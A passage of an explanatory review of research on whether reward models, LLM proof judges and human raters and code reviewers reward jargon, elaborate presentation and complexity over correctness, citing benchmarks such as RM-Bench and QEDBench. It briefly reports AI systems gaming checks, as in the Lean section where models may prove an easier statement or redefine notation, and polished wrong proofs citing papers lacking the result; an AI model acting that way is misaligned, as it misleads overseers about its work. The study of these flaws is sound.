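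The researchers also argue that reward models can turn small imbalances in the data into stronger preferences. Across all five features, having more of a feature correlated on average at −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's choices. The evidence supports a weaker claim for jargon, because the models picked the jargon version in 47.5% of the isolated pairs, less than the 54.4% in the training data. The main problem seems to be that the models failed to learn the dislike concealed by the raters' apparent liking for jargon, not that they exaggerated that liking. Training on pairs that isolate jargon reduces the problem, which suggests that the original data had too few of them.

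These results apply most directly to general questions asked of a chatbot, and they concern only style. The four reward models also provide weaker evidence than four independent tests would, because training on a different set of comparisons might have changed what all four learned.

The vagueness test came closer to science, with 100 questions about research on language technology. Three of the researchers judged the answers because the questions needed specialist knowledge. The reward models scored the vaguer version higher in about 61% of pairs, and miscalibration again exceeded 50%. In one example, the human majority preferred an answer that described particular methods. The reward model gave a higher score to an answer with little under broad headings such as "Technological Approaches" and "Prospective Trajectories", which can make an answer look thorough even without difficult words.

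### Plain right answers against elaborate wrong ones

A reward model that favors elaborate answers does more harm if it also fails to penalize errors. RM-Bench, the 2024 test by Liu and colleagues described earlier, measures how well reward models detect errors, using right and wrong answers written in three styles.

One of its mathematics problems is to find where the function tan(arccos(x²)) is defined. The right answer is every number from −1 to 1 except 0, because at 0 the formula gives the tangent of a right angle, which is undefined. The wrong answer excludes 1 and keeps 0. The short version of the right answer reaches the result in a few sentences. The most elaborate version of the wrong answer has a heading for each stage and a box around the final result.

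For mathematics and code, GPT-4o answered each problem many times, and the researchers kept one right and one wrong answer. For general chat, the researchers prompted GPT-4o to insert factual errors into right answers. Because the same model wrote both answers, a reward model cannot pick the right answer by recognizing the style of a stronger writer. GPT-4o then removed the formatting to make a "detailed" version and summarized that version to make a "concise" one.

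Let A(x, y) be the share of problems on which a reward model scores the right answer in style x above the wrong answer in style y. With C for concise, D for detailed and F for formatted:

Hard accuracy = [A(C, D) + A(C, F) + A(D, F)] / 3

"Easy" accuracy uses the opposite pairings, in which the right answer is the more elaborate one. "Normal" accuracy averages the three cases in which both answers have the same style. Guessing gives 50% on each measure.

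In 2024, the reward model with the best average, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, had a hard accuracy of 46.6%. That average covers four subjects and is raised by safety, where the model scored about 93%. Its hard accuracy was 33.9% in chat, 30.7% in code and 28.4% in mathematics. When the wrong answer to a mathematics problem was more elaborate, the model scored it above the right one more than 70% of the time.

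Hard accuracy alone does not show why a model fails. Three models from 2024 illustrate the difference:

| Reward model | Subject | Hard | Normal | Easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Mathematics | 28.4% | 65.9% | 87.6% |
| | Code | 30.7% | 56.9% | 75.9% |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | Mathematics | 67.4% | 68.2% | 64.9% |
| | Code | 37.1% | 56.6% | 76.3% |
| Tulu 2.5 13B (DPO, HH-RLHF data) | Mathematics | 64.7% | 50.6% | 38.0% |
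| | Code | 57.3% | 53.2% | 46.5% |

Skywork's mathematics accuracy rises steeply from hard to easy, so style had a large effect. To estimate it roughly, suppose that being right adds s points to an answer's score, that a more elaborate style adds t points, and that the Bradley–Terry formula applies. Easy accuracy is then σ(s + t) and hard accuracy is σ(s − t). The figures in the table give s ≈ 0.51 and t ≈ 1.44, so style added almost three times as much to the score as being right did. The same values predict a normal accuracy of 63%, close to the actual 66%. In code, style added about six times as much as being right, mainly because the model barely distinguished right programs from wrong ones.

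InternLM2's accuracy in mathematics was almost the same whatever the style of the answers, but in code, elaboration reduced its accuracy as readily as it reduced Skywork's. A reward model that is resistant to elaboration in one subject may therefore not be resistant in another.

The Tulu model scored well on the hard mathematics comparisons in RM-Bench because it favored plainer answers, which are the correct ones in those comparisons. When the two answers matched in style, it did no better than guessing. Detecting a bias toward elaboration with RM-Bench therefore requires comparing the hard and easy figures.

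Liu and colleagues also tried Nvidia's Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, which scores correctness and verbosity separately. In principle, the correctness score should ignore length. In mathematics and code, however, the correctness scores of right and wrong answers overlapped heavily, so they were of little use for telling the two apart.

The difference in length between elaborate and concise answers in RM-Bench also varies by subject. In mathematics, the formatted wrong answers average 720 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the concise right ones average 319. In code, the averages are 658 and 503. Any difference in results between the two subjects could therefore partly reflect the larger length gap in mathematics.

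### Scores since 2024

The best results have improved a lot. *Patterning in Practice*, from September 2026, lists published reward models with hard accuracies of up to 93.5%. This figure is also an average over four subjects, so even with a perfect safety score, the leading model must average at least 91% across chat, code and mathematics. On these problems, such a model seldom scores a wrong answer with elaborate formatting above a correct one.

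Other recent reward models are more easily misled. *Skywork-Reward-V2* gives results for models of several sizes built on Alibaba's Qwen3 family:

| Size (parameters) | Hard | Normal | Easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 54.8% | 78.0% | 90.3% |
| 1.7 billion | 59.7% | 83.4% | 93.0% |
| 4 billion | 67.9% | 84.7% | 92.1% |
| 8 billion | 70.1% | 85.7% | 91.9% |

As model size increases, easy accuracy hardly changes, but hard accuracy rises by 15 points. The larger models rely less on style, although the 8-billion-parameter version still loses 22 points when style favors the wrong answer. That version also scores well below the 86.5% mentioned earlier for the Llama-based model of the same size, so the choice of base language model matters as well as its size.

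Many reports give only the average of the hard, normal and easy figures, which can hide low accuracy on the hard one. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-based model, for example, averages 82.6%, 12 points above its hard accuracy. *Skill-RM* (2026), which uses a general language model as the judge, averaged 91.5% with a 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model but only 84.2% with a 122-billion-parameter one.

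A developer who trains a reward model on older preference data today can still get one that does worse than guessing when the wrong answer is more elaborate. The Gemma 2 model in *Patterning in Practice*, trained on the same Skywork data as Bharadwaj's reward models, had an easy accuracy of 87.6% but a hard accuracy of 42.4%. The paper also cites earlier work showing that the longer answer wins 56–63% of comparisons in open preference data, and that the scores of reward models trained on such data are strongly linked to length.

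The highest scores may also overstate how well reward models judge harder work. RM-Bench takes its mathematics and programming problems from public collections that current language models solve easily. A reward model that can work out the answer has little need to rely on style, but it may not be able to work out the answer to a research problem. Familiarity with a test can also raise scores. RewardBench 2, another test of reward models, reports that accuracy fell markedly after prompts resembling common training data were removed.

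### Complexity as a separate feature

In *Probing Preference Representations*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied complexity more directly than RM-Bench does, by asking whether reward models track it at all.

A reward model turns a question and answer into a long list of numbers, h. It multiplies these by a set of weights, w, and adds up the results to get the score. Huo and colleagues left the model unchanged and trained a small classifier to read other information from h. One of its tasks was to classify answers as "basic" or "expert" level, using labels from an existing dataset.

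The classifier was right about 91% of the time for most of the reward models, only slightly above the 89.1% for a baseline built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Five different reward models got exactly 90.9%, which would happen if about 91% of the test answers had the same label and the classifier always chose it. With three levels of complexity, accuracy was about 59% for several of the better models and 56.1% for the same baseline, compared with 33% for random guessing.

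Even a perfectly accurate classifier would not show that a reward model favors complexity. The classifier has its own weights, and the reward model's weights w may ignore the numbers that carry information about complexity or use them to lower an answer's score.

Huo and colleagues give an example in which a reward model scored a plain answer above a technical one. The question was what mitochondria do. The plain answer correctly called them the powerhouses of the cell, while the longer, more technical answer wrongly said they build proteins from messenger RNA. The reward model, RM-Mistral-7B, scored the plain answer 1.23 and the technical one −0.92, which under the Bradley–Terry formula gives the plain answer a 90% chance of being preferred. This success was far from typical, since the same model's hard accuracy in chat on RM-Bench was about 13%.

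Better evidence about what reward models do with complexity comes from Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*. They trained small reward models on two large collections of human choices, PRISM and Community Alignment. For each collection they made 25 training sets, arranged so that every comparison appeared in 20 and was missing from 5. They could then measure how much more often a reward model predicted the human choice when it had seen that comparison in training:

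Memorization = P(right choice, comparison seen) − P(right choice, comparison not seen)

They next looked for features of the answers that predicted these probabilities. Their measure of complexity combines nine features, including the number of words, sentence length, syllables per word and the number of named people, places and things. In PRISM, differences in complexity had an average effect of 0.36 on predictions for unseen comparisons and 0.15 for seen ones. In Community Alignment, the figures were 0.20 and 0.10. These numbers are on the study's own scale, not percentages. In both collections, complexity had at least twice as large an effect for unseen comparisons as for seen ones.

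On new comparisons, the reward models did well when people had preferred the longer or more complex answer and badly when they had preferred the simpler one. The models got simpler-answer cases in the training data right mainly by memorizing them. If a learner in that data had chosen the fifty pairs over the difference operators, a reward model like these could memorize that choice but would still tend to favor the more elaborate answer in a similar comparison about another sum.

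Length accounts for much of the preference for jargon and elaboration. In PRISM, the number of different words had an average effect of 0.16 on unseen comparisons, compared with 0.06 for syllables per word, the feature closest to jargon. Longer words had an effect in the same direction as longer answers, which is some sign of a separate preference for difficult vocabulary.

Verhoeven and colleagues used models with only 1 billion parameters and trained them past the point of best accuracy, because they wanted to study memorization. A smaller run with 3 billion parameters gave similar results, but neither size is strong evidence about the largest reward models. The effects are also associations, since the researchers did not rewrite answers to make them more complex. About 60% of the PRISM comparisons come from conversations about values or controversial subjects, where answers seldom have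 a checkable result.

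## In mathematics and physics, does elaborate presentation change which solution scores higher?

In school mathematics, padding a right answer can raise or lower its score relative to a wrong answer, depending on the reward model. Fein and colleagues found this by comparing short right answers, long right answers and wrong answers of ordinary length. They used problems from GSM8K, where each problem has one correct number, so they could lengthen a right answer and still know it was right.

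Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small language model, attempted each problem 100 times, and the researchers kept one right answer and one wrong one. The same model then rewrote the right answer at greater length, and five reward models scored all three versions.

Answer length affected all five models. The older model that favored wordy answers, built on the language model DeBERTa, did no better than guessing when both answers were of ordinary length. Its higher accuracy when the right answer was long therefore came from its preference for length, not from an ability to check arithmetic. Several of the newer models instead chose the right answer less often when it was long.

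### Why correcting for length can overshoot

The developers of the newer models had selected their training data to stop length from raising the reward. But long answers are often rightly preferred because they tend to contain more information, so a correction that removes the whole advantage of length also removes the part that is justified.

Suppose that 100 extra words typically add one point to a score. Of that point, 0.6 reflects the useful information that extra words usually bring, and 0.4 is bias. A developer who sees only the total takes off one point per 100 words. Padding that adds no information then loses a net 0.6 points per 100 words instead of gaining 0.4. The long right answers in the experiment averaged 293 more words than the wrong ones, so they would lose about 1.8 points at that rate. If being right is worth 1.5 points, the wrong answers would score higher.

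These figures are invented, and selecting training data corrects for length less directly than subtracting a penalty does. But a developer who aims for scores that do not rise with length could easily get the same result, and checking the correction on a broad mix of questions may not reveal the problem. On RewardBench 2, which covers chat and safety as well as reasoning, one of the newer models still gave longer answers somewhat higher scores (the rank correlation between length and score was 0.27, compared with 0.61 for the DeBERTa model).

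The practical harm in school mathematics may be small. Fein and colleagues also used reward models to pick the best of 64 generated answers to each GSM8K problem. The chosen answer was right 62.1% of the time on average, and removing the length signal inside the reward models raised this only to 62.8%. Scores were barely related to length among those answers even before the removal.

The main experiment tests a plain right answer, an elaborate right answer and a plain wrong one, but omits the most worrying comparison, an elaborate wrong answer against a short right one. It therefore cannot show whether padding helps wrong answers outscore right ones, which RM-Bench does test. The padding also added words, not advanced methods, so a reward model that gives a lower score to a wordy account of the fifty pairs might still reward a solution that uses difference operators.

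### Hedged answers

An answer can also look expert by sounding sure. Fein and colleagues began some answers with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", using questions from four datasets, including a multiple-choice version of GSM8K. When the right answer had this hedge, the reward models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average.

Hedging a right answer is a small fault if the answer is easy to check, so it would be fair to score it slightly lower, but not below a wrong answer. All five models also preferred a confident wrong answer to a hedged wrong one, even though the hedge would warn a learner to check. Training on such scores would teach a model to drop its warnings when they are useful.

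### How often do flawed proofs pass?

Many proof problems have no final number to check, and even when there is one, the argument behind it can be wrong. So the grader has to read the whole argument, and the error may be a single line in several pages.

*QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of LLM judges with experts on university mathematics. Five language models wrote more than 1,300 proofs for 272 problems. Forty-eight experts with doctoral-level training graded the proofs from 0 to 1, with 0.9 or more counting as a pass. Seven LLM judges then graded the same proofs. The table gives the results for three of these judges. Its two approximate figures are calculated from the rest of the table and the experts' pass rate of 67.7%.

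| Judge | All proofs passed | Invalid proofs passed | Valid proofs failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% | about 9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% | 12.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% | about 2% |

Out of 1,000 such proofs, the experts would fail 323. GPT-5.2 Pro, the judge that passed the smallest share of invalid proofs, would pass 123 of those, so about one in six of the proofs it passed would be invalid. DeepSeek-V3 would pass 128 invalid proofs and fail 83 valid ones. Because these mistakes partly cancel out, its overall pass rate is almost the same as the experts', and a developer who compared only pass rates would think it an excellent judge.

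Gonzalez and colleagues argue that some of the false passes occur because judges reward proofs that look rigorous, but their direct evidence is thin. Two judges, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen 2.5 Max, graded proofs with denser LaTeX (the code used to typeset formulas) more leniently, but the correlations were only 0.16 and 0.17, or about 3% of the variation. GPT-5.2 Pro showed no such tendency and still passed 38% of the invalid proofs. The study did not compare grades for plain and elaborate versions of the same flawed proof, so the false passes may simply be missed errors.

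Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, came a little closer to answering this question. They planted errors, such as a lemma used without justification, in correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. The resulting 48 solutions kept much of the wording and structure of a correct proof. Human annotators and a range of language models marked them from 0 to 7.

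The measure of agreement was quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 when two graders always give the same mark and 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance. It weights a three-point disagreement nine times as heavily as a one-point disagreement. The human experts reached 0.76 with each other. No model reached 0.70, even with a correct solution and a marking scheme, and the best model reached only 0.53 without them. A judge is therefore much less reliable when it has to work out the mathematics itself, as a reward model usually must.

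Most of the grading errors by the four models that Ospanov and colleagues examined most closely were too generous. With the correct solution provided, Kimi K2.5 gave 2.2 points too many on average, Qwen3.5-27B 1.7 too many and Gemini 3 Pro 1.4 too many. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was 0.7 points too strict.

DeepSeek-V4-Flash was also strict in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), where its pass rate was 3 to 7 percentage points below the experts', depending on which model had written the proofs. The study tested three cheap judges on 435 proofs and found kappas from 0.61 to 0.73. The best judge on one collection of proofs was the worst on the other, and vice versa. Many LLM judges, but not all, are therefore lenient toward flawed proofs, and a result for one judge on one set of problems poorly predicts results for other judges or problems.

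Automatic graders look much more accurate when researchers average their marks. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports that an automatic grader's average marks for 14 models correlated with experts' averages at 0.96 on easier problems and 0.93 on harder ones, but it still recommends that people check individual grades. Averages are enough for ranking finished models, because marks that are too high and too low partly cancel out. Training rewards one answer at a time, so a high mark for a flawed proof directly reinforces it.

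#### What experts find in polished research proofs

Human referees have described what a persuasive but incomplete proof looks like. First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, gives AI systems research problems with no published solutions. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports on 39 solutions that four systems produced to ten problems. At least two specialists refereed each solution. Between them, the systems solved seven of the problems with no more than minor flaws.

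The referees repeatedly complained that the solutions treated routine steps in great detail and passed quickly over the hardest ones. Some solutions attributed a key step to "standard arguments", and others cited papers that did not contain the result. This resembles the circular explanations in which a technical term hid a gap, and the detail in the easy parts may make the gap harder to notice. These referees noticed the gaps, but they worked in the field of each problem and knew which steps were hard. A rater with a general mathematics degree would be less likely to notice them.

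The scoring for First Proof's third batch, in October 2026, discouraged such bluffing. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a wrong solution could earn a negative score, while a blank page or an openly partial result earned zero for correctness. Reward models create roughly the opposite incentive when they score a confident wrong answer above a hedged one.

Other teams try to keep style out of the marks. *RMA* (2026) describes instructions for expert graders to ignore writing style, length and any guess about where a solution came from. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) explains that MathArena, a platform for testing models on mathematics, had a language model rewrite every proof for the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad in one standard format before grading. Three LLM judges then marked each proof, and the team used the lowest mark because, in its experience, such judges are too generous.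 People also reviewed the results. The team did not test in detail how much the panel of judges helped.

### Valid proofs marked down

LLM judges also reject good proofs, sometimes in ways that favor elaboration. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 gave marks averaging 0.14 and 0.15 below the experts' on a 0-to-1 scale. Gonzalez and colleagues explain that the experts accepted proofs that left routine steps unstated, while the judges required every step to be written out. A model trained on those marks would learn to spell out what a specialist already knows. The extra steps might help a student, but the model would be rewarded for them regardless of the reader.

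The judges fail valid proofs less often than they pass invalid ones. Even DeepSeek-V3, which failed the largest share of valid proofs, failed only about one in eight, while it passed two in five of the invalid ones. The same study found the largest inflation in combinatorics, where Llama 4 Maverick marked 0.36 points above the experts on average. Whether marks are too high or too low depends on the branch of mathematics as well as the judge.

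The experts also often took off 0.5 points or more when a proof used an advanced theorem instead of the derivation the problem was about. Gonzalez and colleagues tried to make the judges equally strict with marking rules that penalized theorems from beyond the course. GPT-5.2 Pro's marks agreed with the experts' about as well with the new rules (a correlation of 0.67) as without them (0.69). The researchers conclude that the judge largely did not apply the rules. The comparison is not quite fair, however, because the experts had graded by the original rules, and a judge that applied the new ones perfectly might have agreed with the experts less.

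A correct proof can also lose marks because its method is unfamiliar. A language model that had seen several correct solutions drafted MathArena's marking schemes for the 2026 Olympiad. Some drafts were so rigid that they excluded small variations on valid approaches, and the team had to rewrite most of the drafts. The team later found that even minor wording problems had often misled the judges. In First Proof's second batch, by contrast, one system impressed the referees by solving a problem on random differential equations differently from the human solution. The referees could judge the new argument on its merits, which is hard for a grader that mainly compares a proof with a reference.

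### When only the final answer counts

Grading by matching the final answer removes most of the effect of presentation, because the grader ignores the solution's style. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) used this method to grade 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, which would typically take a leading specialist about a day or less each.

Physicists often give their results as formulas, and two correct formulas can look quite different. One problem was to calculate how fast axions, a hypothetical kind of particle, turn into light inside a solid. The researchers specified the axion's mass and speed, the properties of the material and so on, and asked for a number. They could have asked for a formula and had an LLM judge decide whether it was equivalent to the expert's, but that would have introduced another source of error.

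The best system, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with web access and tools for writing programs, got 49 of the 50 problems right. The researchers initially counted several more of its answers as wrong, then went back to the experts who had supplied the problems. In each of these cases, the experts found subtle mistakes in their own solutions, and the model's answer matched the corrected one.

The grading used only the numbers, so presentation played no part in these mistakes. They show instead that answer matching is only as reliable as the answer key. A model trained against the original key would have lost reward for correct physics. Rechecking disputed answers helps, but it cannot catch a mistake that the model and the expert both made. After the final runs, Chandra and colleagues also found that two questions left a convention unspecified, which made more than one number defensible, and they widened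 the key to allow for this.

Faulty questions are especially likely among the problems that models fail. MathArena assembled a set of competition problems that the best models of August 2025 could not solve. At a late stage 24 problems remained, and closer checking found defects in half of them. *Beyond Benchmarks* gives this as a reason for extensive human checking, since a problem may go unsolved because of a flaw in the question rather than a weakness in the model.

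Layout can matter even when a program grades answers against a key, because the program has to find the answer first. Gemini 2.5 Pro almost never put its final answer in the marked box that MathArena's program looked for, so the team added a follow-up request to restate the answer in the right format. The team also has an LLM judge check the program's grading, and people review the cases where the two disagree, fewer than 1% of answers.

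### Formal proofs

Proof checkers such as Lean verify arguments, much as answer matching verifies results. A proof that skips its hardest step with a reference to "standard arguments" will not compile, however polished the rest is. This removes the rater's main difficulty, but only if the formal statement accurately expresses the original problem.

A Lean proof can compile without proving the intended result, so MathArena takes several precautions when it asks models for Lean proofs of recent research results. Two language models must agree that each formal statement matches the original claim, and people then review the statements that pass. When a model submits a proof, the grading program restores the original statement in case the model has proved an easier one. It also rejects any proof that adds assumptions, and checks that the model has not changed the statement's meaning by redefining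 familiar notation.

### What correctness leaves open

When two solutions are both correct, a grader still has to decide which is clearer or uses the better method. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 382 competition problems. It compared two models' proofs only when both were correct, because models often wrote elegant-looking but wrong proofs when they failed to solve a problem. Without that condition, a weak model could score well for simplicity by leaving out the difficult part.

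They measured wordiness by having a language model shorten each proof as far as possible without changing the argument:

Compressibility = words in the original proof / words in the shortened proof

Gemini 3.1 Pro, the wordiest model in the study, wrote proofs with an average compressibility of 3.5, which means a 350-word proof could be shortened to 100 words. DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote the most concise proofs and relied least on heavy calculation. Most of the quality measures were only weakly related to how often a model was right, so rewarding correct answers alone would not reliably produce clear proofs. Asking for a different style changed the proofs but often moderately reduced correctness.

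Petrov and colleagues do not treat the shortest proof as the best. An expert can fill in missing steps and may want a compressed proof, while a beginner may need the steps it leaves out. The plain answer for the sum from 1 to 100, which uses fifty pairs, is already short, but a learner might want another line explaining why there are fifty.

Similar questions remain open for proofs written in Lean. *ProofJudge* (2026) describes a judge that scores proofs that already compile from 1 to 10 on five qualities, including clear structure and good use of results in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. The judge can search Mathlib to check whether a long argument repeats an existing result. A reviewer for the library would ask for a single line citing a known theorem instead of a proof of it from scratch, though the longer proof may look more impressive.

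## Do programmers and code reviewers favor complex code?

Most software teams have a second developer read each change before it is added to the main program, a practice called code review. On GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, the author submits the change as a pull request, reviewers comment on it, and someone in charge of the project merges or rejects it. Unlike most raters in the experiments on jargon, reviewers usually know the subject. They may also have to maintain the code later, which gives them a reason to dislike needless complexity.

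### What reviewers ask for

Software companies tell their reviewers to look for unnecessary complexity. Microsoft's *Reviewer Guidance* includes checks for functions that are too complex and for functionality that nobody needs, which programmers call over-engineering. A function that adds the whole numbers from 1 to 100 would be over-engineered if it could also add dates and fractions that no part of the program uses.

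Companies also discourage large changes. Google's developer guide *Small CLs* says that 100 lines is usually a reasonable size for a change and 1,000 lines is usually too large, and it allows reviewers to reject a change for its size alone. Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, recommends staying under 500 lines, partly because long changes tire reviewers.

Reviewers' comments mostly agree with this advice. In *Understanding Code Understandability Improvements in Code Reviews*, Oliveira, Santos and colleagues (2024) read 2,401 reviewers' comments on particular lines of code in 363 open-source Java projects. About 42% concerned making the code easier to understand. Of the 385 of these that they examined more closely, 18.2% were about complex, long or inadequate logic and 13.2% were about unnecessary code. Together, the two complaints make up about 13% of all the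 comments. One such request is to replace `map.keySet().size() > 0` with `!map.isEmpty()`, a more direct way to check that the map isn't empty.

Reviewers also ask for additions, though. Their most common complaint about understandability (22.3%) was missing or poor documentation, and fixing that usually makes a file longer.

The programmers made 83.9% of the changes that reviewers had requested to make code easier to understand. The odds that they accepted one of these requests were 2.69 times the odds for other comments, which implies that they accepted about 66% of the others.

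This evidence covers only complexity that reviewers noticed, so it can't show how much they let through without comment. It also comes from people who maintain a shared program. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025), on training models to match people's preferences in code, assumes that people prefer simple and concise code. That describes these reviewers reasonably well, but a paid rater who will never see the code again has less reason to care whether it is simple.

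### Two ways to measure complexity

Cyclomatic complexity, the older of the two common measures, is the number of independent paths through a piece of code. For a single function, it is 1 plus the number of points where the program can go either of two ways, such as an "if" or a loop. This ten-line function in Python adds up the even numbers from 1 to n:

```python
def sum_even(n):
    if not isinstance(n, int):
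        return 0
    if n < 1:
        return 0
    total = 0
    for k in range(1, n + 1):
        if k % 2 == 0:
            total = total + k
    return total
```

The first "if" catches input that is not a whole number, and the second catches zero and negative numbers. With the loop and the "if" inside it, that makes four decisions, so the cyclomatic complexity is 5.

The company SonarSource introduced cognitive complexity in 2017 to measure how hard code is to understand. Muñoz Barón, Wyrich and Wagner (2020) explain its rules in *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity*. Each break in the straight-line flow, such as a loop or condition, adds 1, plus 1 for every loop or condition it is inside. Shorthand that condenses several statements into one adds nothing. In the function above, the first two "ifs" and the loop add 1 each, and the last "if" adds 2 because it is inside the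 loop, for a total of 5.

A programmer could write the same function without the early exits by nesting the loop inside the check for positive numbers, and that check inside the check for whole numbers. The four decisions would then add 1, 2, 3 and 4. Another programmer might keep the early exits but replace the loop with the formula `(n // 2) * (n // 2 + 1)`, where `//` divides and rounds down. For n = 100, the formula gives 50 × 51 = 2,550.

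| Version | Lines | Cyclomatic complexity | Cognitive complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early exits and a loop | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Everything nested | 8 | 5 | 10 |
| Early exits and a formula | 6 | 3 | 2 |

The nested version is shorter than the first but has twice the cognitive complexity. The version with the formula scores lowest on both measures, but a beginner may find it the hardest to follow because nothing in the code shows why the formula works. Neither measure accounts for how hard the mathematics is. Both also largely miss over-engineering that spreads a simple job across many small functions without adding any decisions.

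### Do the measures predict understanding?

Muñoz Barón and colleagues combined data from ten experiments, with 427 pieces of code and about 24,000 individual evaluations, to test whether cognitive complexity predicts how well people understand code. Few experiments measured everything, so the number of experiments behind each result varies.

| What the experimenters measured | Experiments | Average correlation with cognitive complexity | Range |
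|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken | 9 | 0.54 | −0.03 to 0.94 |
| Rating of how easy the code was to understand | 4 | −0.29 | −0.57 to −0.04 |
| Share of correct answers about the code | 6 | −0.13 | −0.52 to 0.57 |

People spent longer on complex code and rated it harder to understand, but they made barely more mistakes. Muñoz Barón and colleagues suggest that the extra time made up for the difficulty. A rater with a deadline can't always take extra time, so complexity might cause more mistakes in paid rating work than it did in these experiments. The experiments also used mostly simple code. In nine of the ten, at least half the snippets had a cognitive complexity of 4 or less, which is lower than the score of the ten-line function above.

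The lower ratings are some evidence that programmers don't favor complex code, but the participants were rating how easy the code was to understand. They weren't asked which code was better or which programmer seemed more skilled. People who rated jargon gave different answers to questions about comprehensibility and satisfaction, and programmers might also rate code differently if asked about its quality.

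Experiments on particular code patterns have produced less consistent results. One such pattern is the ternary operator, which writes an "if" as a single expression (`a ? b : c` means "b if a is true, otherwise c"). Oliveira and colleagues describe one experiment in which people misread code containing it and a similar experiment that found no such problem. In a third study, practitioners said it made no difference to understanding. In Oliveira's own sample, one reviewer asked an author to replace an "if" with a ternary operator to make the code more readable, while a reviewer on another project asked for the reverse. A developer who wants to train a model to write "simple" code would have to decide whose idea of simple to use.

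### Large changes get less attention

A reviewer who dislikes complexity can still miss the faults in a complex change. Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Does Order Matter?*, studied 330,343 multi-file pull requests from 182 GitHub projects. The odds that any given file received a comment fell by about 8.7% with each additional file in the pull request.

Suppose a file in a five-file pull request has a 20% chance of getting a comment, or odds of 1 to 4. In a 15-file pull request, the odds would be about 40% of that, so the chance would fall to about 9%. An author who spreads a simple change over ten extra files would more than halve the chance of a comment on the file that matters, even if the extra files irritate the reviewer.

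Fewer comments do not necessarily mean more missed bugs. Rahman and colleagues counted a file as having a hidden bug if the next change to it was a bug fix, which they identified from words such as "bug" and "fix" in the change's description. By this rough measure, pull requests with about ten files had the lowest risk of hidden bugs, and very small and very large ones had a higher risk. They suggest that a change to two or three files may give reviewers too little context. Files that later needed a fix had also received slightly more comments than others, so a comment doesn't guarantee that the reviewer found the bug. These results are all associations, and large changes may differ from small ones in other ways.

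A controlled experiment with 106 people, which Rahman and colleagues also describe, provides better evidence that reviewers run out of attention. Participants were 64% more likely to find a bug in the first file on the list than in the last. A file's place in the list doesn't depend on how sophisticated its code looks, so admiration can't explain this result.

According to *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?* (2023), earlier research found that reviews of smaller changes were more effective. Larger changes received more comments in total and went through more rounds of revision, though they may still have received fewer comments per file.

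Large changes do not seem to take longer to approve. In *Do Small Code Changes Merge Faster?*, Kudrjavets, Nagappan and Rastogi (2022) found no relationship between the size of a change and the time until it was merged, either in 845,316 pull requests from 100 popular projects or in about 400,000 reviews on two other platforms. Reviewers may read large changes less closely, or most of the time before merging may be spent waiting for someone to start the review. The times when a change was opened and merged aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

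Reviewers also seldom give size as the reason for rejecting a change. Kudrjavets and colleagues cite a study of two large open-source projects, Eclipse and Mozilla, in which excessive size accounted for 0.3% of rejections. Teams may have a rule against large changes and still accept most of them.

### Polished answers to programming questions

*Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues, 2024), the best-known study of programmers and chatbot answers, is often taken as evidence that programmers fall for elaborate answers. Kabir and colleagues put 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, to the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and checked the answers sentence by sentence. They found incorrect information in 52% of the answers and redundant, irrelevant or unnecessary material in 77%.

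GPT-3.5 is now several generations old, so the 52% is not a good estimate of current chatbots' error rate. How people responded to the wrong answers still matters, because raters may face the same problem with harder questions today.

Kabir and colleagues asked 12 people, most of them students, to compare ChatGPT's answers with answers that programmers had posted on the site. Participants had 20 minutes each and could search the web and run the code. In 56 comparisons, they preferred ChatGPT's answer 35% of the time, and they failed to recognize incorrect answers 39% of the time.

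Kabir and colleagues found that 77% of the ChatGPT answers participants preferred were wrong. However, they had picked eight questions for this part of the study, and ChatGPT had answered five of them incorrectly, so a random choice among its answers would have been wrong about 62.5% of the time. Participants preferred a ChatGPT answer only about 20 times, so the gap between 62.5% and 77% amounts to roughly three answers.

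The participants did not like verbosity either. On a five-point scale, they rated the human answers higher for conciseness (4.16 against 3.69), correctness (4.41 against 3.21) and usefulness (4.21 against 3.42). The two sources scored about the same for comprehensiveness.

In interviews, seven of the 12 participants said they had missed errors because ChatGPT's explanations seemed logical and insightful, and its solutions were comprehensive and easy to read. Four preferred its polite, well-structured language, although two others preferred the casual style of the human answers. One participant said of ChatGPT, "It feels like it's trying to teach me something". These people were responding to thoroughness and polish. The reasons Kabir and colleagues report do not include complicated code, which is close to the opposite of a solution that is easy to read.

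Ten participants also named correctness as a main reason for their preferences, so when they chose a wrong answer, they had probably missed the error rather than knowingly put good writing ahead of correctness. It is unclear whether the polish caused them to miss it, because Kabir and colleagues did not test a plain version of the same wrong answer. Six participants blamed their own lack of expertise. In a statistical test, familiarity with the topic was not associated with missed errors, but with only 12 participants, the test could easily have failed to detect a link.

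### Votes on AI-written programs

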